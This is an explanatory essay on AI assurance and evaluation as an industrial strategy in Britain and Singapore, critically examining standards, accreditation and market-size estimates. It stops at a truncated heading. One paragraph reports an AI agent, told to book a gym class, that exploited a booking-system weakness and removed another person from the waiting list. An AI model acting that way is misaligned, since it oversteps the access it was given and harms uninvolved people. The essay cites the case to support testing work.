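# When AI Safety Evaluation Becomes a National Industrial Strategy

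## AI evaluation, AI assurance and the bodies that carry them out

AI evaluation measures what an AI system can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. AI assurance is broader. It covers measuring, evaluating and communicating whether people can trust a system, and includes audits, risk assessments and checks on management as well as tests. Governments back both to protect the public. Several, most openly Britain and Singapore, now also treat the work as a sector of the economy that can create jobs, win foreign customers and raise the country's standing. *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024), a guide from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), opens with a minister's forecast that assurance would become "an economic activity in its own right".

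The term "assurance" came from accountancy and passed into cyber security and quality management before anyone applied it to AI. DSIT divides assurance into gathering data on how a system performs, judging the data against a benchmark or a rule, and reporting the result to the people who have to rely on it. Researchers who test AI models usually use "evaluation" to mean the gathering and the judging together.

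### A hospital chatbot, from standard to accreditation

Suppose that a British hospital wants a chatbot to answer patients' questions about their medicines and appointments. The small software company that supplies it rents a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of the day, from a large developer rather than training its own. The company adds a search over the hospital's leaflets, filters that block some requests, and a link to the booking system. Similar products exist. In 2025 the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), ran a pilot that matched 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 outside testing firms. The foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) lists among the products a public health assistant and a tool that summarises medical reports at Changi General Hospital.

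A technical standard is an agreed document that sets out a method, or requirements that a product or organisation should meet. Expert committees write standards under bodies like the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), where the British Standards Institution (BSI) represents Britain. A standard for test methods would set out how to question the chatbot and count its mistakes, but a performance standard would be needed to define how many mistakes are too many. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) describes the lack of any universal pass mark as a common difficulty. Test methods are also unsettled. The hospital's tester could follow IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), but its guidelines are voluntary. DSIT wrote in 2024, "Without standards we have advice,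 not assurance". By that test, a good part of what the sector sells is still advice, since the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) says that standards for AI systems and for the firms assuring them are still developing.

The next step is evaluation. The hospital at Changi worried about wrong facts in a summary and wrong follow-up recommendations for individual patients, and its tester used historical data. For the hypothetical chatbot, a testing firm might write 1,000 questions in the words patients use and ask a pharmacist to mark the answers. If 970 are right, the hospital knows the error rate on those questions, for that version of the chatbot, on that day. It cannot tell from the score whether the 30 errors were misspelt clinic names or tenfold overdoses. The Singapore AI Safety Institute therefore advises testers to identify failures that are unacceptable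 whatever the average, and to fix and retest until they are gone.

Even if a chatbot gives no dangerous answers to 1,000 representative test questions, its true rate of dangerous answers could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000 (at the usual 95% level of confidence). At that rate, a chatbot that handles 20,000 questions a month would give about 60 dangerous answers a month.

Besides the score, the hospital's board will want an assessment of what could go wrong, a check on the handling of patient records, a plan for monitoring after launch, and the name of someone who can switch the chatbot off. Assurance is the work of collecting this evidence, judging it and explaining it to the board. The supplier, the hospital or an outside firm can do it. If the outside firm neither built nor deploys the system, its work counts as third-party assurance. The assessor's access limits how reliable the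 conclusion can be. According to the UK government, access ranges from full sight of a system's inner workings to the relevant documents alone, so two firms could each report that they had "assured" the chatbot after seeing very different evidence.

Certification is a formal statement that a product, process, person or organisation meets stated requirements. The software company might seek a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI inside an organisation. An auditor from a certifying body such as BSI would then examine the company's leadership, risk management and operational controls, but would not put 1,000 questions to the chatbot. A patient who saw the certificate on the hospital's website could easily assume that the chatbot itself had been tested. In the focus groups for DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), members of the public looked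 for shortcuts such as familiar brands and quality marks when they judged a technology. Individual auditors can also be certified, by bodies such as the training company PECB. The hospital might most want a certificate for the chatbot itself, but the British roadmap left the certification of AI products out of its scope.

Accreditation is a formal finding that a testing or certifying body is competent and impartial within a stated scope. In Britain, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) makes that finding, and its *Accreditation vs Certification* says its job is to "check the checkers". UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)* lists two standards for certifiers of AI management systems: ISO/IEC 17021-1, which applies to any body that audits management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements for AI. So UKAS assesses BSI and BSI audits the software company,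 but neither assesses the chatbot's answers. The scope of accreditation can be very narrow. In an example UKAS gives, a laboratory accredited to test saliva for COVID-19 is not necessarily accredited to test other samples or to test for other diseases.

Singapore uses the word "accreditation" for something closer to the test itself. Under its *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, the AI Verify Foundation assesses firms that test AI applications and recognises them for 12 months. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) adds that the recognition covers specific testing competencies, not every type of AI system. The foundation says accreditation does not guarantee that a tested system is safe, and does not cover emergent risks, connections to other companies' systems or changes made after the test. Those exclusions would apply to the chatbot's link to the booking system and to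 any later version of the rented model. The published criteria are technical competence, good standing, finances, operational capacity, a match between the business a firm declares and what it can do, and a commitment to do business in Singapore. They do not include impartiality, which is half of what UKAS means by accreditation.

### Testing the application and testing the model beneath it

A model is the trained component of an AI product, and an application (many sources call it a system) is the product built around it. In DSIT's example, GPT-4 is a model and ChatGPT is a system that uses it. Testers often compare models on standard benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers, and publish the scores in league tables. A high score is weak evidence that the hospital's chatbot works well. The model may do well on medical exam questions, but the chatbot may still quote an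 outdated leaflet, or its filter may block the answer when a patient asks what to do after a double dose.

An application test therefore tries to reproduce real use. For a tool that writes medical notes, the Singapore AI Safety Institute recommends testing with summaries of the kind that pass between clinicians and patients rather than with multiple-choice questions. Testers should access the application as users do, with the same filters, tools and memory, but isolate it from live services so that no test cancels a real appointment. When something fails, testing each component separately helps locate the fault, which in the chatbot might be in the search, the filter or the model.

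Tests of the model cover risks that the hospital has little reason to check, such as whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. They also examine whether it could contribute to a loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct them. Thousands of applications may share one model and therefore these hazards. Reassuring results would not show whether the hospital's chatbot gets doses right, nor would correct doses show whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

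In 2025 the AI Verify Foundation called for effort to shift from the safety of models to the reliability of applications. It considered work on models necessary but insufficient for hospitals, banks and airports. This is sound advice for a hospital but more debatable as a national priority, because it moves attention towards applications, which already have customers with budgets.

The division is less clear for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) reports that IMDA's newest toolkit covers the tools an agent uses and whether it stays within its permissions. One of the incidents IMDA's chief executive cited at the launch involved an agent told to book a gym class. The agent found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waiting list. A hospital chatbot that can change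 appointments could remove a patient from a waiting list in the same way.

### Three kinds of tester

Developers test their own systems and have the best access to them. They can examine a model during training, long before outsiders know it exists, and fix the problems they find. But they also want to sell the model, and Martin Cooper, summarising the 2024 British research for BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, gives this conflict of interest as a central reason for independent checks. He also cites the range of skills that a thorough review requires. Members of the public in the focus groups distrusted checks carried out only by profit-seeking developers. A business that deploys someone else's model, as the hospital does, may also test it in-house. It has less access to the model than the developer but knows its users better.

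Commercial third parties sell tests, audits, software or advice. They work within a scope that the client agrees to, and the client is usually the business whose system they examine. The first five firms accredited in Singapore include the local practice of PwC, a global accountancy firm, and specialists such as Resaro. The UK government describes third-party firms as a relatively small portion of Britain's assurance market, and DSIT includes AI developers among the market's suppliers.

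State and non-profit bodies test frontier models without selling the results. The best known is Britain's AISI, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and now called the AI Security Institute. METR, in California, is a non-profit example. In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a joint trial on a single model. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) presents the trial as a proof of concept for testing across borders. These bodies can study dangers that no customer has asked about, but they need the developer's cooperation to see a model before release. AISI's remit covers the security risks of advanced AI, a much smaller field than assurance as a whole. Singapore's institute has a broader scope and publishes advice on testing ordinary applications.

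### Why governments promote the sector

Industrial strategy is state action to make a chosen sector of the economy grow. Governments usually defend it on one or more of four grounds, and all four appear in the case for AI assurance.

Market failure is the most general reason for government to intervene. A market left alone may supply too little of something valuable. A hospital that cannot tell a careful test from a superficial one will tend to buy the cheaper one, and a developer has little reason to pay for tests of harms to other people. The UK government acknowledges that the quality of the assurance on sale is unclear and that incentives to invest in new methods are weak.

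Another argument for support is that a young industry needs help until its firms gain skill and scale. The AI Verify Foundation takes this view. It describes technical testing as in "nascent supply", charges no accreditation fees and offers to introduce accredited firms to customers. Critics reply that officials may back the wrong firms and that help is hard to withdraw once given. For national security, a state may also want people of its own who can judge what a powerful model makes possible, whoever built it. The final reason is export earnings. DSIT calls Britain a "first mover" in assurance and hopes to capture part of a world market, while Singapore, in Chee's account, wants a global reputation as a testbed for AI safety.

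The different grounds for supporting AI evaluation favour different tests. Market failure and national security are reasons to fund tests that customers neglect, while export earnings are a reason to develop whatever tests foreign customers will buy.

The policy is recent. In November 2023 governments met at Bletchley Park in England and signed a declaration that, in DSIT's summary, recommended safety testing of frontier models. Britain and the United States announced the first national AI institutes at about the same time. DSIT published its study of the British assurance market a year later, when the country had no fully active certification scheme for AI assurance. The roadmap followed in September 2025, and that November BSI (2025) announced that it had become the first certifier with UKAS accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001. The pace increased in 2026. BSI (2026) gained American accreditation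 in March. IMDA and EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) records that in April Singapore proposed an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, for benchmarking and red teaming generative AI (red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail). techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) reports that Britain launched a consortium in June to prepare an AI assurance profession. In August UKAS accredited PECB (2026) to certify people who implement and audit AI management systems, and on 14 October Singapore named its first five accredited testers.

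The central question about this policy is whether it favours tests that firms can standardise and sell over examining severe risks that no customer will pay to have examined. One view is that it does, because money, standards and skilled people go where the customers are, and a government that measures success by revenue and exports will steer them there. The opposing view is that a commercial sector builds the methods, trained staff and habit of outside scrutiny that any country needs to examine severe risks well.

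## The economic case for an assurance sector and how its size is estimated

Ministers who promote AI assurance as a sector rely on four claims: distrust slows the adoption of AI, assurance reduces that distrust, the market supplies too little assurance without help, and a country that starts early can keep its lead and sell abroad. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways (2024) make all four in *Assuring growth*, a brief for the Social Market Foundation, a British think tank. Both were researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). They want public money for safety technology, and much of their case is commercial.

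### Distrust, adoption and assurance

Driverless cars are the brief's main example of distrust. In an American survey, 93% of people had concerns about them, and safety was the main one. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways link those concerns to slow growth forecasts for the industry. They add that worries about data security, bias and invented facts discourage businesses from using AI in general.

Adoption figures only partly support the claim that distrust keeps businesses from using AI. In the UK government's *AI Adoption Research*, 80% of businesses neither used AI nor planned to, but some may see no use for it rather than distrust it. Bharier, Etheridge and Morais, in *AI Adoption and Workforce Change in SMEs*, found that over half of the small and medium firms answering a British Chambers of Commerce survey in early 2026 used AI, up from about a third in 2025. These firms adopted AI before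 Britain began preparing an assurance profession that June. Most used generic tools such as ChatGPT or Copilot, and around one in ten had a bespoke system. A mistake is unlikely to do much harm when a firm uses a chatbot to draft emails, so the claim about distrust is more convincing for hospitals, banks and the armed forces, where mistakes can be more serious.

There is less evidence that assurance reduces distrust. In the focus groups for DSIT's 2024 study, 35 members of the public cared as much about who checked a system as about how. That suggests independent checks could raise trust, but the focus groups collected opinions and did not track whether anyone used a product because it had been tested. An earlier report by the consultancy Frontier Economics, *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for AI governance*, models the link between consumers' trust and the size of the AI market.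 It concludes that greater trust could offset some of the cost of regulation, but describes the finding as indicative because so little information exists.

Assurance can also increase people's trust in a system without making the system more trustworthy. DSIT cites a World Privacy Forum review in which 38% of AI governance tools mentioned, recommended or used faulty metrics that could cause harm. A bad test that reassures a hospital's board will speed up adoption as much as a good one, at least until a patient is hurt. Defenders of the policy can answer that long-run growth depends on quality because scandals would destroy the market. That is probably right for failures that customers notice, but less reliable for harms that are rare, delayed or hard to trace to the system that caused them.

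### Four reasons the market may supply too little

DSIT commissioned Frontier Economics to measure the British market and explain what limits its growth. *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* identifies four barriers: unequal information, benefits that go to outsiders, uncertainty about the AI market, and failure to coordinate. The hospital chatbot from the previous section can illustrate each one.

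Information is unequal when a hospital struggles to tell a careful test from a superficial one. If the careful test costs £60,000 and the superficial one £15,000, and both end in a favourable report, careful testers will lose business or cut corners. Testers face a similar problem with developers, who know far more about their models than they have to reveal.

Some of the benefit of a test goes to people who did not pay for it. Say the careful test is worth £40,000 to the hospital and £5,000 to each of ten other hospitals with the same chatbot, because the supplier fixes any fault for all of them. The total benefit is £90,000, well above the cost, yet no single hospital has reason to buy the test. Economists call the £50,000 that goes to the others a positive externality.

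Uncertainty discourages investment because a testing firm may spend two years building a tool for one set of rules and then find that the rules have changed, or that new models need a different tool. DSIT cites a study by the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a group of British regulators, which suggests that British customers increasingly looked to foreign laws, such as the EU AI Act and New York's law on bias audits, when choosing assurance products.

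Coordination fails because testers want agreed standards before they invest, while standards committees want to see what works in practice before they agree on any. The vocabulary is also unsettled, and 31% of the business leaders in DSIT's survey cited the lack of standard international terms as a barrier to understanding.

All four mechanisms are plausible, and Frontier drew them from economic theory, the features of the market and interviews. How much assurance they suppress is less clear. DSIT estimates the gap between current turnover and possible spending at £1.08 billion to £5.05 billion, a nearly fivefold range. The gap also does not prove that the market has failed, because some customers may have reasonably decided that assurance was not worth the price.

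Companies may also adopt assurance voluntarily to protect their reputations and win customers' trust, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body whose view is reported in Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace use market forces to professionalise AI assurance*. The case for public support is therefore weakest where a failure would embarrass the buyer of assurance and strongest where it would harm outsiders. Better information and agreed standards would mostly help hospitals buy tests they already have reason to want. Of Frontier's four barriers, the one about outsiders gives the clearest reason to fund tests that no buyer wants. Rising assurance sales would not show that anyone was carrying out those tests.

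### Whether an early lead lasts

DSIT's main evidence for a British lead is that the country's assurance market is bigger, relative to the economy, than those of the United States, Germany and France, though the American market could still be much larger in absolute terms. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways also cite Britain's AISI, its research talent and start-ups such as Mindgard and Holistic AI. They count Deloitte's purchase of Gryphon Scientific, which had tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic to find chemical and biological dangers, as proof that British companies can find a niche, but Gryphon was an American company. In their brief, they also call the world market "still very much up for grabs", which is a reason to hurry but also to doubt that a head start is secure.

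Keeping a lead takes capital. In the UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* (2025), which covers the whole AI industry, investors described Britain as good at starting companies but short of the money to expand them. One business representative advised founders to incorporate in the United States and keep a British subsidiary. If assurance firms follow that advice, Britain may keep the jobs but lose much of the profit and control.

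The export claim has no measured baseline because Britain's trade statistics have no separate category for AI services, let alone for assurance. The sector study used foreign offices as a proxy and estimated that about 22% of specialist AI companies with British headquarters export services. Exports of software licences and computer services, the categories most likely to contain AI, doubled between 2018 and 2023 to £33.1 billion, then reached £33.2 billion in 2024.

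### What the £1.01 billion contains

DSIT counted 524 firms supplying assurance in Britain: 84 specialists, 225 AI developers, 182 diversified firms that sell it alongside other things, and 33 companies that adopted AI and assure it in-house. Together they employed an estimated 12,572 people and produced £1.01 billion of gross value added (GVA).

GVA is the value of what a sector produces minus the goods and services it uses up. If a firm charges £50,000 to test the chatbot and spends £15,000 on computing and an outside pharmacist, its GVA is £35,000. GVA is therefore smaller than revenue, and the two are easy to confuse. *Where are we now with AI assurance* (2025), from the chartered accountants' institute ICAEW, gives the £1 billion as revenue. Across the British AI industry, revenue was about twice GVA.

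The specialists account for £0.36 billion, a little over a third. The other £0.65 billion comes from 440 firms that mostly do something else, so that figure depends on how much of their work counts as assurance. A morning that an engineer at a model developer spends looking for errors, for example, could count as assurance or as ordinary product development. Such divisions can be rough. The sector study used web data to estimate how many of a diversified company's employees worked on AI, then assigned the company AI revenue in proportion.

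Developers are the largest group, at 43% of the firms. The 2025 roadmap is about third-party assurance, but the GVA figure in its foreword covers the whole market, including developers' work. The total could therefore rise because developers test more of their own products, even if independent testing does not grow.

The specialists' figure is also puzzling because it averages about £4.3 million a firm, although DSIT describes the firms as mostly very small, small and medium businesses. By comparison, the sector study's 3,292 dedicated AI companies averaged about £0.7 million. Either a few large firms produce most of the specialists' total, or the two studies differ in what they count.

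The number of assurance companies depends on the definition used. Besides the 524 companies, the UK government's roadmap gives a figure of 161 "UK-based" assurance firms. The sector study used a language model to classify companies from web descriptions, and it tagged 15% of 5,862 AI companies, or about 880, as "AI assurance". DSIT's claim that the number of specialists grew from 17 to 84 in two years compares two different studies, so part of the increase may come from a more thorough search.

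Even the year of the estimate is approximate. Contracts Finder (2023), the government's register of public contracts, records a £159,725 contract with Frontier for work on AI assurance that ran from November 2023 to March 2024. If this contract was for the market study, as the dates suggest, Frontier did most of its work before companies could have produced accounts for 2024.

### Two projections for 2035

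The British assurance market would have to grow by about 18% a year to go from £1.01 billion to £6.53 billion in the eleven years to 2035. Frontier Economics and the body of DSIT's study both present this as the result of growth continuing at roughly the rate of the previous five years, even if many of the barriers remain. In the study's foreword, however, the Secretary of State wrote that the market "could move beyond £6.53bn by 2035 if action is taken".

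Both statements could be true if government action pushed the market above the trend. The policy's benefit would then be only the amount above £6.53 billion, for which the study gives no figure. Someone who read only the foreword would probably credit the government with the whole increase.

The roadmap raised the projection to £18.8 billion, which requires growth of about 30% a year. In its foreword, Feryal Clark, then minister for AI, gave the figure as a minimum ("over £18.8 billion"). Her statement to both Houses on the same day, reproduced in the UK Parliament's *Roadmap to trusted third-party AI assurance* (2025), gave it as a maximum ("as much as £18.8 billion"). Neither text explains how the figure was calculated.

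Both make the larger figure depend on removing barriers to AI adoption, not barriers to assurance. DSIT calls assurance a "derivative product", meaning that firms buy more of it as they use more AI. This is in tension with the argument that assurance leads firms to use AI. Both effects may be real, but if adoption and assurance rise together, the totals alone will not show which caused the other, and growth that would have happened anyway could be credited to the policy.

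Ministers prefer to compare AI assurance with cyber security. DSIT's foreword valued Britain's cyber security assurance at nearly £4 billion. That figure was probably for the whole cyber security industry in 2019, since an earlier independent report on the UK government's website gives nearly £4 billion as the industry's contribution that year. According to the UK government's *Cyber security sectoral analysis 2026* (2026), the sector's GVA is now about £9.1 billion, up 17% in a year. Annual growth of 18% is therefore plausible, but sustaining it for eleven years is a demanding assumption. At £18.8 billion, AI assurance would be about twice the size of today's whole cyber security sector.

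Britain appears not to have repeated the 2024 count, which techUK, the technology industry's trade association, was still quoting in 2026. The market would now be worth about £1.4 billion on the lower path and about £1.7 billion on the higher one. A new count might not show which path Britain is on, because a different rule for dividing up developers' work could shift the total by more than the £0.3 billion gap.

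There are indirect signs of growth. The GVA of the whole British AI industry doubled to £11.8 billion between 2023 and 2024, but nearly all the added revenue came from diversified companies, and some of it was relabelled existing work, according to the sector study. In January 2026, *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Knack, Shute and Ashurst), a study for the Alan Turing Institute, still found both supply and demand limited in those sectors.

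### The $276 billion world market

The largest number in the debate is a forecast that the world will spend $276 billion on AI assurance technology in 2030. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways attribute it to "new modelling" at the start of their brief and name Juniper Ventures as the modeller in the Q&A at the end. DSIT's study claims that assurance will become a "multi-billion-dollar industry", and its online copy links to the same Juniper report beside that claim.

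Juniper is a San Francisco firm that invests exclusively in AI assurance, according to DNV, a Norwegian company that sells assurance and has put $2.5 million into Juniper's second fund. Juniper therefore gains if other investors and governments believe the market will be enormous. Its forecast may still be right, but this incentive is a reason to check it.

The model starts from $1.6 billion in 2023. To reach $276 billion seven years later, the market must grow by about 109% a year. At that rate, it would be worth about $30 billion in 2027 and $63 billion in 2028. Gartner (2026), a research company, forecasts $4.8 billion and $7.7 billion in those years for "securing AI", a narrower category. It covers software and platforms that protect AI models and applications and help organisations comply with regulation (Tarre, 2026, *Gartner sees securing AI market hit USD $4.8bn in 2027*). Juniper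 also includes hardware, services, ways of marking AI-generated content, and research on aligning AI systems with their developers' goals. For the two estimates to agree, those additions would have to make up more than four-fifths of the 2027 total.

ISE Magazine's *New Report Projects $8 Billion Opportunity for AI Systems Security by 2030* reports similar forecasts from the Dell'Oro Group, another research company, of nearly $8 billion for AI systems security in 2030 and up to $400 billion for all enterprise spending on AI. An assurance market of $276 billion would equal 69 cents for every dollar of that enterprise spending. The comparison is loose because governments and AI developers also buy assurance technology, but the $276 billion forecast looks very high.

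The brief uses this figure to estimate Britain's potential revenue from assurance. Britain had about 8.5% of the world cyber security market in 2022, and 8.5% of $276 billion is $23.5 billion, which the brief rounds to "almost $24 billion (£18 billion)" of annual revenue by 2030. The brief acknowledges that the return is difficult to predict, but its estimate still applies Britain's share of an older industry to a very optimistic market forecast. British assurance firms would have more revenue in 2030 than the country's whole cyber security sector has now (£14.7 billion). The £18 billion is close to the roadmap's £18.8 billion, but the brief's figure is revenue in 2030 and the roadmap's is GVA in 2035.

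The brief describes its category as "quite distinct" from DSIT's list of assurance techniques because the category includes technologies that do not yet exist. The $276 billion figure therefore does not indicate future demand for the audits and tests that British firms sell today.

### Why GVA is a poor measure of safety

DSIT left non-profit organisations, universities and research institutes out of its figures because they do not sell commercial services. The £1.01 billion therefore excludes the work of, for example, a charity that finds a dangerous flaw in a widely used model and publishes the result for free.

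Gross value added (GVA) also doesn't measure the quality of commercial assurance. Suppose two firms each charge a supplier £50,000 to evaluate its hospital chatbot, and have the same costs. One discovers that the chatbot sometimes recommends a tenfold overdose, while the other checks only the paperwork and misses it. Both firms contribute equally to GVA. If every hospital could run a reliable test for £500, patients would be safer, but the sector might shrink.

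GVA shows whether firms can pay wages and stay in business, and it allows comparison with other industries. It was not meant to measure how much harm the sector prevents, so ministers should not treat it as a sign that AI is getting safer. Frontier Economics wrote in its earlier study that nobody could yet quantify the benefits of preventing harm from AI. If a government can measure sales but not harm prevented, it will find it easier to manage the policy by sales.

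### The objection to industrial policy, and the reply

The general objection to promoting AI through industrial policy is that the government becomes a partner of the companies it may later have to restrain. It needs their investment and growth figures, and it has a reason to avoid news that would frighten customers. The objection also applies to assurance, even though its product is scrutiny, because testing companies grow when AI sales grow. A department that has promised an £18.8 billion sector would find it awkward to announce that much of the sector's work is superficial. To its credit, the British government has said openly that the quality of these services is unclear.

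Another objection is that public money may just move skilled people from one employer to another. The roadmap reports that assurance firms already struggle to find staff with the right mix of skills. If a subsidised firm hires an engineer away from AISI, the sector's GVA rises while the country's ability to study severe risks may fall. The brief for the Social Market Foundation proposes a similar trade-off on a small scale, taking £10 million from AISI's existing budget to fund early-stage assurance technologies.

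Supporters reply that the state cannot pay for enough testers alone. At the sector's average GVA of £80,000 per worker, the roadmap's £11 million fund for new assurance methods would cover about 140 of its 12,572 workers for a year. Paying customers support the rest, some of whom could help in an emergency or move into public service. The state already depends on them to some extent. In its account of the Turing Institute's work on defence and security, techUK lists skills shortages in government and a lack of resources among the reasons for buying third-party assurance.

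The reply is persuasive about the number of people but less so about their skills. Someone who has built automated tests for a bank's chatbot could probably learn to test whether a model helps with cyber attacks. Someone who reviews risk registers would have much more to learn. DSIT, citing the regulators' forum, notes that smaller assurance providers tend to sell "hands-off governance audits". How much of the sector's growth would be useful against severe risks depends on the kinds of work that make up the £1.01 billion, which DSIT's headline figures do not break down.

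## How governments build the sector

An assurance sector's capabilities depend partly on what the state pays for. A government can train people, fund research, give away software, introduce testers to customers or buy tests itself, and each choice helps a different sort of firm. Britain has put most of its effort into the assurance workforce and the underlying science, while Singapore has concentrated on connecting testing firms with businesses that need them.

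### Britain's choice of a profession

In the 2025 roadmap, the UK government compared three ways to help customers recognise a good tester: certifying the individuals who do the work, certifying the processes they use, or supporting accreditation of the firms that employ them. It chose to start by certifying individuals.

Certifying a process would mean giving a quality mark to something such as a firm's method of auditing for bias. BSI already sells a service that tests algorithms and datasets in line with ISO/IEC 24027, an international document on measuring bias. If two firms held a certificate for that method, a hospital would know they were measuring the same thing in the same way, and foreign customers would recognise the certificate.

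Time and expense were arguments against certifying AI testing methods. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, approval took six months to a year on average, and many firms stayed out because of the expense. After a year's wait, an AI testing firm's certified method might no longer suit the models its clients were using. Many firms also used a different set of checks for each client, so one certificate would cover only part of a job. Certification would also wrongly imply that experts already agree on the best methods.

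Accrediting assurance firms was similarly difficult. Their services differ so much that general requirements would be hard to write, and there are few standards to assess the firms against. The government thought the most practical step was accredited certification of their management systems, which checks that a company can deliver a consistent service. A certified testing firm would be well run but could still miss an error as serious as a tenfold overdose.

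That left professionalisation, which the government says can take two forms. A professional certificate shows that someone has learned a subject. Registration requires an authority to assess a person's skills and experience against professional standards, as in dentistry and law. The model is the UK Cyber Security Council, which wrote a standard of competence for its field and recognises separate specialisms within it. But the government considered it too early for a regulated body of AI assurance professionals, and asked a consortium to do the preparatory work.

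The UK government launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium with BCS, and it started work in June 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026). In its first year, the consortium is to produce a voluntary code of ethics, a framework of the skills assurance work requires, and a map of the information testers need from their clients. A certification or registration scheme would come later, perhaps starting with auditors because auditing is relatively mature.

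A code of ethics could help a tester refuse a client who wants a model's dangerous answers left out of a report. But if the code is voluntary and there is no register of testers, nobody can strike off a tester who agrees.

The map of information may matter more than the code, because even an excellent tester can do little without detailed information about a system. Assurance firms told the government that they often struggle to get the information they need. Some clients fear for their trade secrets, some do not realise how risky their systems are, and some have never kept the relevant records. One technical remedy is a secure enclave, a protected computing environment where an outsider can run tests without taking the model away. AISI, the AI developer Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, have piloted enclaves for evaluation. The government plans guidelines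 on what ordinary clients should share, but it has said only that it will "explore levers" to put them into practice, so a hospital's supplier, for example, can still refuse for now.

The skills framework also has to cover different kinds of auditor. In research for the roadmap, the Alan Turing Institute found that people who audit a company's governance need leadership and strategic skills, while those who assess the technology need a deep understanding of complex AI systems. Both need to know their sector and be able to judge a system's wider effects on society. Firms mostly train auditors themselves because outside courses are expensive and of little practical use. If the new profession gives everyone the same title, a hospital might hire an expert in risk registers when it needs someone to test a system with 1,000 questions. Separate specialisms, like those in cyber security, would reduce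 that danger.

Accreditation has moved faster than the government expected. The government had complained in its roadmap that no organisation with UKAS accreditation issued any of the existing certificates in AI assurance skills. In August 2026, only two months after the consortium's launch, PECB gained that accreditation for certifying people who implement and audit AI management systems. The consortium may therefore have to build its profession around certificates that training companies already sell. BCS also offers a certificate, in building AI ethically, and had called for registration of assurance professionals before it became the government's partner. It knows the subject well, but it would also benefit from a scheme that made such certificates more valuable.

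### The innovation fund and the measurement centre

The roadmap's main spending commitment was the £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund. Of all the British measures for the sector, it comes closest to addressing severe risks. The government said the money would support new ways to identify and address the risks of "high-capability AI systems". It said the market would not develop these methods alone because incentives are weak and outside firms see little of how developers build their models.

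The Fairness Innovation Challenge, which ended in March 2025, was a small precedent for the new fund. Through it, DSIT gave just over £500,000 to four teams to develop ways of auditing AI for bias in health care, recruitment, finance and higher education. The teams' solutions are now public, so any testing firm can use them. The new fund was to open its first round of applications in spring 2026.

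Most of the money appears to have gone to the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's national institute for metrology, the science of measurement. Its *NPL to establish new Centre for AI Measurement*, published in January 2026, calls the centre a "cornerstone" of the fund. ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future* and Greenberg's *UK Launches New Centre for AI Measurement* both put the government's contribution at £10.5 million. If all of this comes out of the £11 million, the centre takes about 95% of the fund and leaves £0.5 million for everyone else, roughly the cost of the fairness challenge. OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), an entry in a database of national policies, lists the fund as active in July 2026 but names no recipients. The centre may pass some of its money on, since the programme for its launch promised details of future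 funding.

A measurement institute can help AI testers work out why their results differ. Suppose two laboratories each ask the same chatbot 500 questions about medicines, and one finds 91% of the answers right while the other finds 94%. If both drew their questions at random from the same large pool, a gap of at least three points would appear by chance about one time in fourteen. Stricter marking or differently worded questions could also cause it. Metrologists have long experience in separating such causes, stating the uncertainty of a result, and defining exactly what an instrument measures. With their help, a hospital could tell whether a new version of the chatbot that scored lower than the old one was actually worse.

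The same methods would improve tests for severe risks. Evaluators testing whether a model can break into computer networks also need to know how much a score would change if they repeated the test. AISI evidently sees the connection, since one of its deputy directors agreed to speak about measurement science at the centre's launch.

But the centre's stated aims are mostly commercial. NPL wants to help companies bring assurance tools to market faster and to give Britain "a distinct competitive advantage". The OECD says the fund concentrates on the eight sectors of the government's industrial strategy, and the database lists it as support for spreading AI among firms. The fund began with the dangers of highly capable AI, but it could end up mostly helping manufacturers and banks adopt ordinary AI products.

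Much depends on which problems the centre tackles first. In September 2026, it asked testing firms, developers, buyers, researchers, regulators and standards bodies for evidence on this. Crick (2026) explains in *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK* that the questionnaire covered gaps in what testers can do, the barriers to closing them, and where public support would help. Responses closed on 9 October. A consultation is a good way to find problems that firms have noticed, but it is less likely to reveal dangers nobody has budgeted for, unless researchers or officials raise them. Crick, a professor who writes about digital policy, also noticed that the form had no separate category for the media, sport or culture, although people in those fields could choose "other".

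The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) scheduled the official launch of the Centre for AI Measurement for 10 November. NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch* lists Advai, a testing firm; Frontier Economics; the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank; and techUK for the panel on the sector's priorities. The list includes no hospital, bank or other customer. Frontier's speaker, Emily Campbell-Ratcliffe, previously held senior roles on assurance at DSIT, the department that commissioned Frontier's market study. People in a small field often move between government, consultancies and suppliers, so the centre would benefit from hearing from more people who rely on test results but don't sell them.

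### Free software from AISI

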